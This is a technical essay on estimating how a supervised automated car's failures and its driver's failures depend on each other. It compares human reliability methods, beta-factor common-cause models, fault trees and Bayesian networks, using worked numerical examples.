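For a supervised car, the result depends on whether the analyst counts the automation and the driver as one crew. If so, the driver's conditional failure probability is 1, which means the driver provides no backup. Otherwise it is 0.151. The table was not designed to settle this choice, which changes the probability nearly sevenfold. A dependence level found this way can also be too pessimistic in the control room. *Assessing Dependency in SPAR-H* (2017) assumes that analysts should not expect to apply dependency often and gives guidance on how to avoid overusing it.

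In the NRC's more recent method, the analyst considers what the earlier failure changes for the person who acts next. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) divides the work into three steps. The analyst first checks whether two human failures share a function or system, a short stretch of time, personnel, a location or a procedure. If they share none of these, they are independent. If both depend on a procedure whose defects probably caused the earlier failure, and nobody has a chance to correct it, dependence is complete.

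Most pairs fall between these extremes and go on to a screening step. For each thing the two failures share, the analyst either explains why it doesn't matter or assigns it an impact value, and then combines the values with the basic HEP:

P(S | A) = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…

P₁, P₂ and so on are the impact values. The value is 0.05 for a biased mental model or a situation that has become partly unfamiliar, 0.1 if both apply, and 0.3 for a plainly wrong mental model. For time pressure, the value depends on the ratio of the time available to the time required. It is 0.001 for a ratio between 3 and 4, 0.01 between 2 and 3, and 0.1 between 1 and 2. Below 1, failure is certain. A third, detailed step recalculates the HEP from the changed conditions.

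Algebraically, this is THERP's formula again, with d equal to 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…, but the analyst now builds d up from named causes. Kichline and colleagues wrote the procedure for pairs of human failures in nuclear plants. If an analyst borrows the values for a car anyway, the two supervisors might look like this:

| | Attentive safety driver | Monitoring user, silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mental model | Slightly biased by the car's smooth driving: 0.05 | Wrong, because the user believes the car has seen the hazard: 0.3 |
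| Time available ÷ time required | Between 2 and 3: 0.01 | Between 1 and 2: 0.1 |
| Degree of dependence | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Conditional failure probability | 0.069 | 0.376 |
| Demands per joint failure | 145,000 | 26,600 |

Both probabilities are lower than the 0.151 and 0.505 that THERP's levels give. One reason is that Kichline and colleagues tell analysts to count only what the earlier failure has changed, and to leave out conditions that would have existed anyway, such as darkness. Their procedure therefore covers causal chains but not common causes, and an analyst who applied it to a k averaged over all demands would miss the covariance. The analyst would have to apply it to each class of demand separately, with that class's own k. In the earlier example where the automation's failure also made the supervisor's task harder, d is 0.39 for hard demands and 0.015 for ordinary ones.

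The time rule is also too coarse for events that last a few seconds. On the motorway bend, the ratio is 1.9 for an average driver who expects a failure and 1.1 for a surprised one. Both drivers get an impact value of 0.1, although their predicted failure rates are about 1% and over 75%. If the half second needed to steer back counts as time required, the surprised driver's ratio falls below 1 and failure becomes certain.

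An analyst also cannot use drivers' observed takeover times as the time required, because drivers respond more slowly when they have more time available. On the same bend, the ratio of time available to time required is slightly worse at 50 mph than at 70 mph, even though the margin is larger.

### One shared event instead of many pairs

The latest nuclear method eliminates most pairwise adjustments. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, completed it in 2025, and Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*. Under the older approach, a plant model can produce tens of thousands of combinations of human failures to evaluate. In the new method, analysts look for a credible scenario in which one cause, such as a misreading of the situation, makes a whole group of actions fail. They add that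 cause to the fault tree as a single event and join it to each action in the group with an OR gate. Peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws in April 2026 but asked for better documentation of how analysts identify the shared events.

This structure would suit a vehicle. Suppose that 40 of the automation's 100 failures in a million demands happen because something hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the driver until it is too late. An analyst can place the event "pedestrian hidden from both" beneath both the automation's failure and the supervisor's. The shared event then contributes 40 joint failures, and the other 60 automation failures contribute about 0.6 if they are independent of the supervisor's, for a total of 40.6 per million, or one in about 24,600 demands. Unlike a rating of "high dependence", this model identifies a cause that the developer can act on, for example by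 lowering the speed past parked vans.

### Minimum values for joint error

All these methods can miss a cause, so HRA analysts often set a minimum for the joint probability of several human errors, whatever the calculation gives. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) trace the practice in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*. An NRC guide to good practice suggested that the combined probability of all human failures in one accident sequence should not go below 0.00001 without justification, because random events such as a heart attack are hard to rule out. Later documents sometimes relaxed the minimum to 0.000001. Presley and colleagues found no particular technical basis for either number.

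In a supervised car, the rule as written would have no effect, because there is only one human failure, with a probability of 0.01. Even two people who each failed independently at that rate would have a joint failure probability of 0.0001, ten times the minimum.

An analyst might instead apply the minimum to the joint failure of the automation and the supervisor. In the running example, this would raise the probability of joint failure from 0.000001, the product under independence, to 0.00001, and accidents would go from one every 10 million miles to one every million. To justify the minimum, the analyst would need a cause that could disable both channels, such as ice on the windshield in front of both the camera and the driver. The heart attack is a poor justification. It can defeat several actions by the same operator, but in a car it disables only the driver, so it belongs in k.

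Presley and colleagues also warn that if two accident sequences each receive the minimum because of the same possible heart attack, the total counts that heart attack twice. For a car, an analyst might list ten ways for the automation to fail and give each one a joint probability of at least 0.00001. The total would be 0.0001, as high as if there were no supervisor. Thornsbury and colleagues keep a minimum in their method, but they model it as a single event beneath almost every operator action, so a fault-tree program can count it once.

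Presley and colleagues think the minimum is best used to test a finished analysis. The analyst calculates the risk without it, then again with it. If the result is still acceptable, the unknown causes don't affect the decision. If it isn't, someone has to examine the accident scenarios responsible and explain why the low figure is credible.

### Can a machine's failure take the place of a human error?

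In THERP's equations, the earlier failure is a person's. Swain and Guttmann did not test replacing it with an automation failure, but their description of dependence allows for this. They describe dependence as a continuum that applies to human actions and also to "system events and the human reaction to them". Several of their examples of how one failure affects the next would fit a machine's failure equally well. For example, a failure may set off a sound that makes a person more careful, or it may make the next task harder.

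The algebra also allows the earlier failure to be a person's, a camera's or a brake's, because any conditional failure probability between k and 1 can be written as d + (1 − d)k for some d between 0 and 1. The formula cannot express negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely. Herberger and Boring (2016) describe this in *Human Failure Event Dependence* as error begetting success. Swain and Guttmann left it out because they thought it rare among cooperating plant staff, but it could matter for a car whose visible hesitation reliably alerts its driver.

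The weights are much harder to transfer than the formula. Swain and Guttmann explain most dependence between two tasks by the person's own mental state, including their reaction to knowing about the earlier failure. After a silent failure, the driver doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. A camera and a driver also can't share a mood or a misunderstanding carried over from the previous task, but they do share a scene, and the driver has expectations about the car. These may make dependence stronger or weaker than it is between two operators in a control room, and we can't determine which from the nuclear weights. The time scales also differ greatly, since Thornsbury and colleagues count anything under an hour as short, while a driver may have three seconds.

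Swain and Guttmann's own worked example assumes zero dependence between equipment failures and human errors, but this is a weak argument against the transfer. The people in that example return valves to their normal positions after maintenance, and the valves may later fail for mechanical reasons, so nobody is reacting to a valve that has just failed.

A stronger objection is that nuclear analysts normally treat a machine's failure as part of the definition of the operator's task. Presley and colleagues describe operators as acting in a context that includes the equipment that has already worked or failed, and the HEP for their action reflects that context. Analysts apply dependence levels only when another human failure follows. The equivalent for a car would be to define the task as "take over on a dark road after the car has silently failed to brake" and estimate its HEP directly, which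 would already give P(S | A). Some published takeover models try to estimate the HEP this way.

Mixing the two approaches counts the same dependence twice. If an analyst estimates that a supervisor fails at that specific task with probability 0.505 and then applies high dependence because the automation has failed, the estimate rises to 0.753. A dependence level makes sense only if k describes the supervisor's performance on demands in general.

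An analyst who has only a general k can still use the five levels to find out how much a safety argument depends on the unknown d. Suppose a developer must show that the supervised car in the running example has no more than one accident per million miles. The car has one accident every 10 million miles at zero dependence, one every 1.68 million at low dependence and one every 660,000 at moderate dependence. It meets the target only if d is below about 0.09, which is between the low and moderate levels. Choosing between those levels is a matter of judgment, so the developer would need evidence from drivers before claiming to meet the target.

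## Can a beta factor describe a machine and a person?

Engineers who build redundant sensors and valves use a number much like d, called the beta factor. A widely used standard puts it between 1% and 10% for such parts, and most of that range is below the 0.09 that a developer has to show for the supervised car to meet its target. But these values describe pairs of similar machines, so the developer may not be able to borrow one for a computer and a driver, which are neither similar nor equally reliable.

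### Two identical channels

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in the mid-1970s, and analysts used it to study accidents in gas-cooled nuclear reactors. The model divides a channel's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the redundant channels at once, and the rest are breakdowns of that channel alone. If two identical channels each fail with probability q on a demand, they fail together with probability

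βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If each channel has a failure probability q of 0.01 and β is 5%, shared causes contribute 0.0005 to the probability of joint failure and chance coincidences add about 0.00009. The total of 0.00059 is almost six times the 0.0001 expected if the channels failed independently. Reducing q tenfold for both channels makes joint failures only about 12 times rarer, compared with 100 times under independence.

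The beta term often dominates the result. In a worked example in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), two valves protect a plant from excess pressure, and either can do the job alone. The plant tests them once a year, and β is 10%. By the example's formulas, one valve would fail on about 0.95% of demands and the pair on 0.105%. The second valve therefore makes failure nine times rarer, but it would make failure nearly 80 times rarer if there were no common causes. The beta term accounts for about 90% of the pair's failures. According to the association, engineers typically use the most conservative values of β without a proper evaluation.

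Early critics questioned whether β is a stable property. *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) reviews the dispute. Fleming and a colleague had estimated β for six types of reactor component, found that the values clustered between 0.1 and 0.2, and suggested that β might be a more fundamental measure than the rate of common-cause failures. Others replied that nobody had shown dependent and independent failures to be similar, so there was little reason to take the ratio of dependent failures to all failures. George Apostolakis also objected that the model was built for failure rates over time and could not handle failures on demand, the kind that matters for a supervisor. Later analysts have applied the model to both kinds of failure.

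### How a checklist sets beta

Common-cause failures are too rare in most systems for engineers to measure β, so they usually estimate it from a checklist. In one that R. A. Humphreys published in 1987, an assessor grades eight aspects of a system from "a" (worst) to "e" (best), adds up the weights attached to the grades and divides by 50,000. The resulting β ranges from 0.1% to about 30%. Procedures have the largest weight. A system with the worst grade for procedures and the best for everything else gets a β of about 6%.

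A revised version of this method became a foundation for the checklist in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. (Carmakers have their own standard, ISO 26262, with its own rules on independence.) As Rausand and Lundteigen describe it in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the IEC checklist has 37 questions about whether a particular protective measure is in place, and each "yes" earns points. More points give a system a lower β, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Failures that the equipment's diagnostic tests detect get a separate β. A car would need a similar distinction, because the automation can warn the driver only of failures it has detected.

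| Subject of the questions | Number |
|---|---|
| Separation of the channels | 5 |
| Diversity and redundancy | 9 |
| Complexity, design and experience with it | 6 |
| Analysis of past and possible failures | 3 |
| Procedures and human interface | 8 |
| Competence, training and safety culture | 2 |
| Environment | 4 |

Ten questions therefore concern people, specifically those who design and maintain the equipment. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) gives the wording of such questions. Typical ones are whether staff maintain the channels at different times, and whether designers and maintainers have been trained in the causes of common-cause failures. In these questions, the channels are equipment such as sensors, and a technician who miscalibrates two of them in the same way is a shared cause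 of failure. None of the ten questions covers a person who serves as a channel, as a supervisor does.

The same confusion affects an early claim by the model's proponents that it treats operator errors accurately, since such an error would probably affect identical pieces of equipment in the same way. Samanta and Mitra rejected this even for technicians, because people work in sequence. A mistake on the first of three units may carry over to the second and third, but a mistake on the last affects only that unit. Order matters in a supervised car too. The automation's failure can make the driver's task harder, but a driver looking at a phone doesn't make the software more likely to miss a pedestrian.

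If an analyst filled in the checklist for a car and its driver, the score would barely reflect the fog, short warning and misplaced trust that make a driver fail along with the automation. The environmental questions cover conditions that can damage equipment, such as temperature, humidity and vibration. The pair would also score very well on separation and diversity, because they use different technology and physical principles and share no wiring or design team. As a result, β might end up near the 1% minimum. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) offers the method only for hardware-related common-cause failures, according to its catalogue summary.

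Even for hardware, Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous, that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary, and that improving a system on one or two questions may leave β unchanged.

### One beta for two unequal channels

Rausand explains in *Common Cause Failures* that many common-cause models assume the channels are interchangeable and have the same failure rate. In the running example, the automation fails on 100 of every million demands and the supervisor on 10,000. A β of 5% would mean 5 shared failures per million demands if applied to the automation's failures and 500 if applied to the supervisor's. The two counts must be equal because each shared failure is a failure of both channels, and there cannot be 500 when the automation fails only 100 times. If shared causes account for 5% of the automation's failures, they account for only 0.05% of the supervisor's.

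Engineers with two unlike channels often apply β to the geometric mean of the two failure rates, that is, the square root of their product. Here the mean is √(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001. With a β of 10%, the shared causes alone give a joint failure probability of 0.0001. This equals the automation's own failure probability, so the supervisor never catches a failure. A β of 20% gives 0.0002, which is impossible, because joint failures cannot outnumber the automation's failures. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that the method may give unrealistic results unless the channels' failure rates are of the same order of magnitude. The largest β that avoids an impossible result is

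√(P(A) / P(S)),

or 10% in this case.

Smaller values are misleading too. Leaving out chance coincidences, the method implies that

P(S | A) = β × √(P(S) / P(A)).

With β at 5%, the supervisor fails on half of the automation's failures. If developers then make the automation four times as reliable, the supervisor fails on all of the remaining failures. Koopman and Osyk also expect supervisors to do worse as automation improves, but because people lose focus. Here the decline comes from the averaging in the formula, which would predict it even for a supervisor whose attention never slipped.

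The *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 US assessment of nuclear accident risk, used a geometric mean differently. It took the mean of the lowest and highest joint probabilities considered possible. The lowest is the product of the two failure probabilities, which assumes independence, and the highest is the smaller of those two probabilities. In the running example this gives √(0.000001 × 0.0001) = 0.00001, or a P(S | A) of 0.1. The method never produces an impossible result and needs no data on dependence, but the choice of a geometric mean is arbitrary, as Samanta and Mitra note. They instead fitted several probability distributions between the same bounds and took the midpoint between the lowest and highest medians. For the car, that would give a P(S | A) of about 0.3. The threefold difference comes entirely from the choice of curve. When Samanta and Mitra applied their method to two tasks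 that each fail with probability 0.01, the standard deviation of the result was larger than the result itself.

### Applying beta to the automation alone

The difficulty with unequal channels disappears if β refers only to the automation's failures. Suppose a fraction β of these have a cause that also makes the supervisor certain to fail, and the supervisor fails at the ordinary rate, P(S), on the rest. Then

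P(A and S) = βP(A) + (1 − β) × P(A) × P(S).

In the running example, a β of 5% gives 0.000005 + 0.95 × 0.000001 = 0.00000595. This is exactly the result for THERP's low level of dependence. Dividing both sides by P(A) shows why:

P(S | A) = β + (1 − β) × P(S).

This is THERP's formula with β in place of the degree of dependence, d.

The equivalence depends on using the full P(S) for the automation's remaining failures. Strictly, the analyst should exclude the supervisor's failures from shared causes, which P(S) includes. But these are only 5 of the supervisor's 10,000 failures, so excluding them lowers P(S) from 0.01 to 0.009995 and changes the joint probability by less than 0.01%.

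It matters much more whether the supervisor fails at the ordinary rate on the other 95 automation failures. If many of these happen in poor light, the supervisor's failure rate on them might be 0.05, giving 9.75 joint failures per million demands instead of 5.95. Shared causes also rarely make failure certain. In the earlier example with ordinary and hard demands, the supervisor had some chance of coping with every demand, yet d was 0.45. A β of 45% gives the right total there, but nobody could pick out the 45 automation failures in every 100 that it supposedly represents.

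Because β is a fraction of the automation's failures, it also changes when developers fix failures that have no shared cause. Suppose 5 of the 100 failures have a shared cause, and an update removes 50 of the other 95. β doubles to 10%, although the shared causes are as common as before. A developer who kept using 5% would predict about 3.0 joint failures per million demands, when the true figure is 5.45.

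### Are hardware betas too low for a driver?

Since β and d play the same role in the formula, one table can hold both the hardware and the human values. Its last two columns apply each value to the running example.

| Source of the value | β or d | P(S \| A) | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, logic units | 0.5–5% | 0.015–0.060 | 1.5–6.0 |
| IEC 61508, sensors and final elements | 1–10% | 0.020–0.109 | 2.0–10.9 |
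| Early estimates for reactor components | 10–20% | 0.109–0.208 | 10.9–20.8 |
| THERP, low dependence | 5% | 0.0595 | 5.95 |
| THERP, moderate dependence | 14% | 0.151 | 15.1 |
| THERP, high dependence | 50% | 0.505 | 50.5 |
| Silent failures in the simulator study by Wang and colleagues | 14% | 0.147 | 14.7 |
| Worked example with ordinary and hard demands | 45% | 0.456 | 45.6 |

The highest value in the IEC checklist is between THERP's low and moderate levels. It is below the value from the simulator study and far below the one in the worked example, whose numbers are invented.

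There is good reason to expect higher beta values for a car. A valve often sticks because its own parts have worn out, which has little bearing on the valve next to it. Software doesn't wear out but fails because of the situation it is in, and the supervisor is in the same situation. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about redundant controllers in nuclear plants. A hidden defect causes a failure only when certain operating conditions trigger it, so controllers that run the same code under the same conditions tend to fail together. The paper therefore raises the upper limit of Humphreys's scale from 30% to 99.9% for software. A driver shares the conditions that trigger a defect but doesn't run the car's code, so values that high would be hard to justify.

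### Methods for unlike channels

In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat found 20 versions of the beta-factor model, all of which require expert judgment. Shorthill and colleagues adapted one that lets a component belong to several groups, each with its own beta. In a car, the automation might share a view of the road with the driver and a power supply with a second computer. An analyst can give each of these shared causes its own beta instead of combining them in a single number.

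However, this version still requires identical failure probabilities. Shorthill and colleagues note that if the probabilities differ, the same common-cause failure gets different values depending on which component's probability the analyst uses, as with the 5 and 500 shared failures above. The betas can also add up to more than 1, and the analyst then has to scale them down.

Other proposals drop the assumption that the channels are alike. O'Connor and Mosleh developed a model with three kinds of input, which Shorthill and colleagues list as the probability that a cause arises, the fragility of each component, and the strength of the coupling between them. Fragility here means how likely the component is to fail once the cause is present, and it can differ between a camera and a driver. If a cause arises on a fraction c of demands and always reaches both channels, it contributes

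c × f_A × f_S

to the joint failure probability, where f_A and f_S are the two fragilities. With "hard demand" as the cause, this is the calculation behind the 45.5 joint failures in the worked example. The model suits a car and its driver better than any version of beta, but it requires an estimate of how often each channel fails in each condition. Shorthill and colleagues chose a simpler method because newly designed software may have no such data.

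### Adding safety culture to the score

Govardhan Rao and colleagues extended the IEC checklist from 37 questions to 70, in ten groups, with 12 questions on training and experience. The assessor first rates safety culture, which sets the maximum β at 10% if it is strong, 20% if moderate and 30% if poor. Each of the ten groups then scores 1, 5 or 10 points, with more points for weaker protection, and

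β = (total points / 100) × maximum β.

In their illustration, a set of pressure sensors scores 56 points in a company with a strong safety culture, so β is 5.6%. In a company with a poor culture, the same score would give a β of 16.8%. In the running example, these values correspond to about 6.5 and 17.6 joint failures per million demands.

This scheme could express how one organization affects both the software and the safety drivers. It makes less sense for users who monitor the vehicle, because they don't work for the carmaker. The three maximum values come from an earlier method for space launch vehicles and are based on judgment and experience, so the threefold difference between strong and poor cultures is not a measured effect.

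There is some evidence that hardware checklists give too little weight to how people work. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, examined past railway safety events and found that most common-cause failures had operational causes, whereas the IEC method focuses on design. A 2024 update to part of the standard left the beta method unchanged.

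### When should a named cause replace the beta?

Analysts can include a shared cause in a fault tree explicitly, as an event with its own probability, or implicitly, through a parameter such as β. Rausand recommends explicitly modeling identifiable causes, including human errors, and using β for the remaining causes, which would be unmanageable to list one by one. In one of his examples, two pressure sensors can fail together because solids have plugged their shared pipe connection or because someone has miscalibrated both, and each cause gets its own event. IAEA guidance on nuclear plants likewise reserves common-cause events for dependencies whose mechanisms are not already in the model.

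For a supervised car, an obvious candidate is the pedestrian hidden from both the camera and the driver. In the earlier example, hidden pedestrians caused 40 of the automation's 100 failures per million demands, and all 40 were joint failures. Once these are counted separately, β must cover only the other 60 failures. The developer might use a β of 5% for unidentified shared causes among those 60, which would add 60 × 0.0595, or about 3.6 joint failures, for a total of 43.6. If there are no other shared causes, the total is 40.6 and the β across all 100 failures is 40%. An analyst who applied that 40% to the other 60 failures as well would count the hidden pedestrians twice and get 64.4.

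Cascades, in which one failure causes the next, need explicit modeling in any case. Rausand and Lundteigen cite a definition of common-cause failure that excludes them. A silent drift that leaves the driver too little time to steer back is a cascade, so a beta factor based on this definition doesn't cover it. A model of the driver's time budget can estimate how often such failures occur.

Modeling a named cause is also better than using a fixed β whenever the developer plans to change how often that cause occurs. Suppose restricting where and when the car can drive cuts hard demands from 1% of the total to 0.1%. In the worked example, the automation's failures then drop from 100 to 19 per million demands, and the joint failures drop from 45.6 to 4.6. The correct β is now about 24%, but an analyst who kept the old value of 45% would predict 8.6 joint failures, nearly twice the true number.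 The old β is too high because the restriction mostly removes failures that the supervisor was likely to miss.

If the developer can name a cause but has no data on it, adding it to the fault tree with a guessed probability is no more accurate than using a beta factor, but it does show which probability to measure. For unidentified causes, the beta factor should apply only to the automation's failures, and its value should come from experiments with drivers where possible.

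## How do published models of automated vehicles represent the supervisor?

A model of a supervised car can make the supervisor's failure probability depend on the automation's failure in two ways. It can include a common cause of both failures, such as fog, or a causal chain from one to the other, such as a silent automation failure that leaves the supervisor too little time to respond. In a model with neither, the two failures are independent, so the probability of both is the product of their individual probabilities, even if the model describes sensors or attention in detail.

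### Fault trees and event sequence diagrams

Some fault trees for automated vehicles cover only the machine. Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, put "collision" at the top of a tree and build the rest from the vehicle's subsystems. They assign the parts target failure rates, rather than measured ones, so that the total stays within 100 FIT (100 failures per billion hours).

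Suppose an analyst adds a supervisor to such a tree as a separate basic event, under an AND gate with the vehicle's failures. If the supervisor's failure probability is set to 0.01, the calculated collision rate drops from 100 FIT to 1 FIT. But if the supervisor actually fails on about half of the automation's failures, as at THERP's high level of dependence, the rate should be about 50 FIT. As in any fault tree, the calculation accounts for dependence only if the analyst makes the supervisor's failure probability conditional on the automation's failure.

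An event sequence diagram suits a supervised car better because it keeps events in order. It starts from an initiating event, such as "the car fails to brake for stopped traffic", and branches through later events, such as "the car warns the driver" and "the driver brakes in time", to different end states. Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations*, explain that the frequency of each end state follows from the frequency of the initiating event and the probabilities of the events after it. The automation has already failed when the driver has to respond, so the probability assigned to the driver should be conditional on that failure. The analyst can also give the driver one probability after a warning and another after silence, but the diagram doesn't require them to differ, and the end-state frequencies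 can still be calculated if the analyst enters 0.01 on both branches.

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) have applied this method to heavy trucks with a safety driver on board. *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles* (Cosmin-Spanoche, 2024) models a team made up of the automation, the safety driver, a fleet operations center and, in some cases, a second person in the truck. Cosmin-Spanoche expects safety drivers to stay in trucks after testing ends, because laws and regulations will probably require them.

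One of the truck diagrams begins as the vehicle approaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. A second method, concurrent task analysis, then breaks each team member's part into small tasks and identifies where one member's task depends on another's. For example, if a driver's response begins with an alert from the truck, a missing alert makes the driver more likely to fail. The analysis shows where dependence could arise but does not measure its strength. It produces a list of metrics for fleets to track, covering control transitions, alerts, incidents, fallback and trust, rather than a failure probability. *Automated Vehicle Safety* (Correa Jullian, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same line of work, also presents a framework for deriving metrics.

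Analysts can also assume that the driver fails, without estimating how often. *Safe Transitions Between a Driver and an Automated Driving System* does this for a Level 4 vehicle that exchanges control with its driver. It derives safety requirements for the controls and displays on the assumption that the driver makes one, two or several errors. One of the hazards is mode confusion, in which the driver is wrong about who is driving. Because this approach never relies on a probability that the driver will succeed, it can't understate the dependence, but developers can't use it to estimate how many accidents the driver prevents.

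### A Bayesian network with one shared parent

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow runs from a parent to a child. Each variable has a table of probabilities, and a child's table has a separate entry for every combination of its parents' values. Two children with a common parent and no other connection are independent once we know the parent's value.

The smallest useful network for a supervised car has one parent, visibility, and two children, the automation's failure and the supervisor's failure. Suppose visibility is poor on 10% of demands. The other numbers below are also invented, and they average to the running example's failure probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.01.

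| | Good visibility | Poor visibility | All demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Automation's failure probability | 0.00002 | 0.00082 | 0.0001 |
| Supervisor's failure probability | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| Automation failures | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Joint failures | 0.09 | 4.51 | 4.60 |

The network predicts 4.6 joint failures per million demands with the parent node, but 1 per million if the analyst deletes that node and keeps only the two averages.

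The arithmetic is the same as for ordinary and hard demands, but a network also allows reasoning backwards from an outcome to its causes. Once we learn that the automation has failed, the probability that visibility is poor rises from 10% to 82%. The supervisor's failure probability then becomes

0.82 × 0.055 + 0.18 × 0.005 = 0.046.

If we already knew that visibility was poor, learning that the automation had failed would not change the supervisor's failure probability of 0.055. This network therefore contains a common cause but no causal chain. To add one, the analyst draws an arrow from the automation's failure to the supervisor's, which doubles the supervisor's table from two entries to four. Suppose that after an automation failure, the supervisor fails with probability 0.05 in good visibility and 0.2 in poor visibility. Per million demands, there are then 0.9 joint failures in good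 visibility and 16.4 in poor visibility, for a total of 17.3.

Adding variables to a model doesn't necessarily make the supervisor's and the automation's failures dependent. Many models of takeovers include the driver's trust in the car. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) compares two models of when people take over from an automated vehicle, one with trust and one without. The model with trust fitted the data better (a log-likelihood of −359 against −447, where higher is better) and predicted fewer takeovers as trust rose. But trust is a parent of the supervisor's failure only, because a driver's trust doesn't make a camera miss a pedestrian. It therefore leaves the two failures independent unless something about the automation also influences trust, such as a long record of smooth driving before a rare failure. Similarly, available time links the two failures only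 if the network represents silent failures as leaving less of it.

Large networks also need a lot of data. If the supervisor's failure has five yes-or-no parents, its table has 32 entries, and adding an arrow from the automation's failure doubles that to 64. Analysts rarely have enough observations for each entry, so they ask experts or use a formula to estimate the rest.

### A network of vehicle functions without a driver

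The most detailed use of shared parents is in the safety analysis behind BMW's traffic-jam system. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance by making the road slippery. An analyst who models these effects separately will underestimate how often a late detection coincides with a long braking distance. When analysts can identify such a cause, Werling and colleagues recommend splitting the data by that cause and estimating a failure probability for each part. They mention the beta factor as an alternative but say its value is hard to estimate because failures are rare.

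The main network that Werling and colleagues work through concerns a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. That vehicle's position and angle, along with the BMW's speed, affect how far away each of three sensors detects it. The detection distances, the braking error and the BMW's speed then determine the speed of any collision. The frequency of each combination of positions and speeds comes from data on customers' cars, and the sensors' performance comes from test-track runs. Although they simplified the numbers for publication, the method uses real vehicle data to estimate dependence.

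This network has no variable for the driver. Elsewhere in the framework, the driver may take over when prompted, and the car stops in its lane if the driver doesn't respond. The designers could not rely on the driver for more than that, because the system lets people look away from the road. In another example, a tree falls in front of the car, and the calculation assumes that neither the car nor the driver responds. For the hazards in these two examples, leaving the driver out is equivalent to setting P(S | A) to 1. This assumption is safe, but it doesn't help an analyst whose system relies on a supervisor.

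Werling and colleagues also use a simpler model for early risk estimates. It multiplies the rate of a traffic scenario by the probabilities that the car behaves dangerously, that a collision follows, and that someone is injured. The driver's reaction is part of the collision probability. They warn that the product may be inaccurate if several of its terms depend on a common variable, and they advise using cautious estimates or dividing the scenario into narrower ones. For a supervised car, the probability that the driver fails to correct the steering would need separate values for wet and dry roads if the steering software also fails more often in the wet.

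### Expert weights for a Level 3 takeover

Other models focus on the driver. Liao, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *A human reliability analysis method based on STPA-IDAC and BN-SLIM*, estimate how often drivers fail to take over from a Level 3 car. They list unsafe control actions, such as taking over too late, and trace each one to a problem with information, decision or action. They then connect these problems to performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as fatigue or time pressure that make errors more or less likely. A Bayesian network combines the factors into a human error probability, using expert opinions and empirical data.

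The calculation relies on an older HRA technique, the success likelihood index method (SLIM). In its standard form, experts give each factor a weight, w, and a rating, r, for the situation. The weights add up to 1, and better conditions get higher ratings. The index is the weighted sum of the ratings, and

log₁₀(HEP) = a × Σ w r + b.

The analyst finds the constants a and b from two tasks whose HEPs are known. Suppose a task with an index of 0.9 has an HEP of 0.001, and one with an index of 0.1 has an HEP of 0.1. Then a is −2.5 and b is −0.75, and a driver with an index of 0.5 has an HEP of 0.01.

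Dependence can enter through the ratings. If a silent failure lowers the rating for available time from 0.8 to 0.1, and that factor has a weight of 0.4, the index falls by 0.28 and the HEP rises from 0.01 to 0.05. If the weight is 0.2, the HEP rises only to 0.022. The experts who choose the weight therefore also decide, perhaps without realizing it, how strongly the driver's failure depends on the automation's.

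According to the method's patent abstract, *Human reliability analysis method for automatic driving takeover*, the analyst chooses a scene and a set of conditions before setting the weights, so the resulting HEP is a conditional failure probability for that scene. Calculating a joint failure probability also requires knowing how often the automation needs help in each scene. Multiplying a single average HEP by P(A) would leave out the covariance. This HEP also shouldn't be used for a monitoring user after a silent failure, because a Level 3 car normally asks the driver to take over.

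Liao and colleagues also use the network in reverse to find the main causes of error. They assume that a takeover has failed and see which factors change most. A ranking based on driver errors in general could give too little weight to the conditions that also disable the automation. In the visibility example, visibility is poor in 55% of all the supervisor's failures but in 98% of joint failures.

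### The UCLA takeover study

In the UCLA takeover study, drivers used a simulated Level 3 car that began to tailgate. Correa-Jullian and colleagues recruited 72 volunteers and kept the results of 50, aged 19 to 39, after discarding sessions with problems such as simulator interruptions. The car followed another at 35 to 38 mph with a safety margin of more than 7 seconds. After two to four minutes, it silently cut this margin to 3.5 seconds, so it came too close when the car ahead slowed down. Each person drove four times in random order, with and without a warning in both light and heavy traffic. The warning was an on-screen message that appeared when the time to collision dropped below 5 seconds.

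UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* reports a collision probability of 6% with timely warnings and up to 52% without them. If these are shares of the 50 drivers, they correspond to 3 and 26 collisions, with 95% confidence intervals of about 1% to 17% and 37% to 66%. The two probabilities happen to be very close to the conditional failure probabilities for THERP's low and high dependence levels in the running example, 0.0595 and 0.505. UC Davis also found that the effects of heavy traffic often outweighed the benefits of warnings, so the 6% should not be applied to every failure with a warning.

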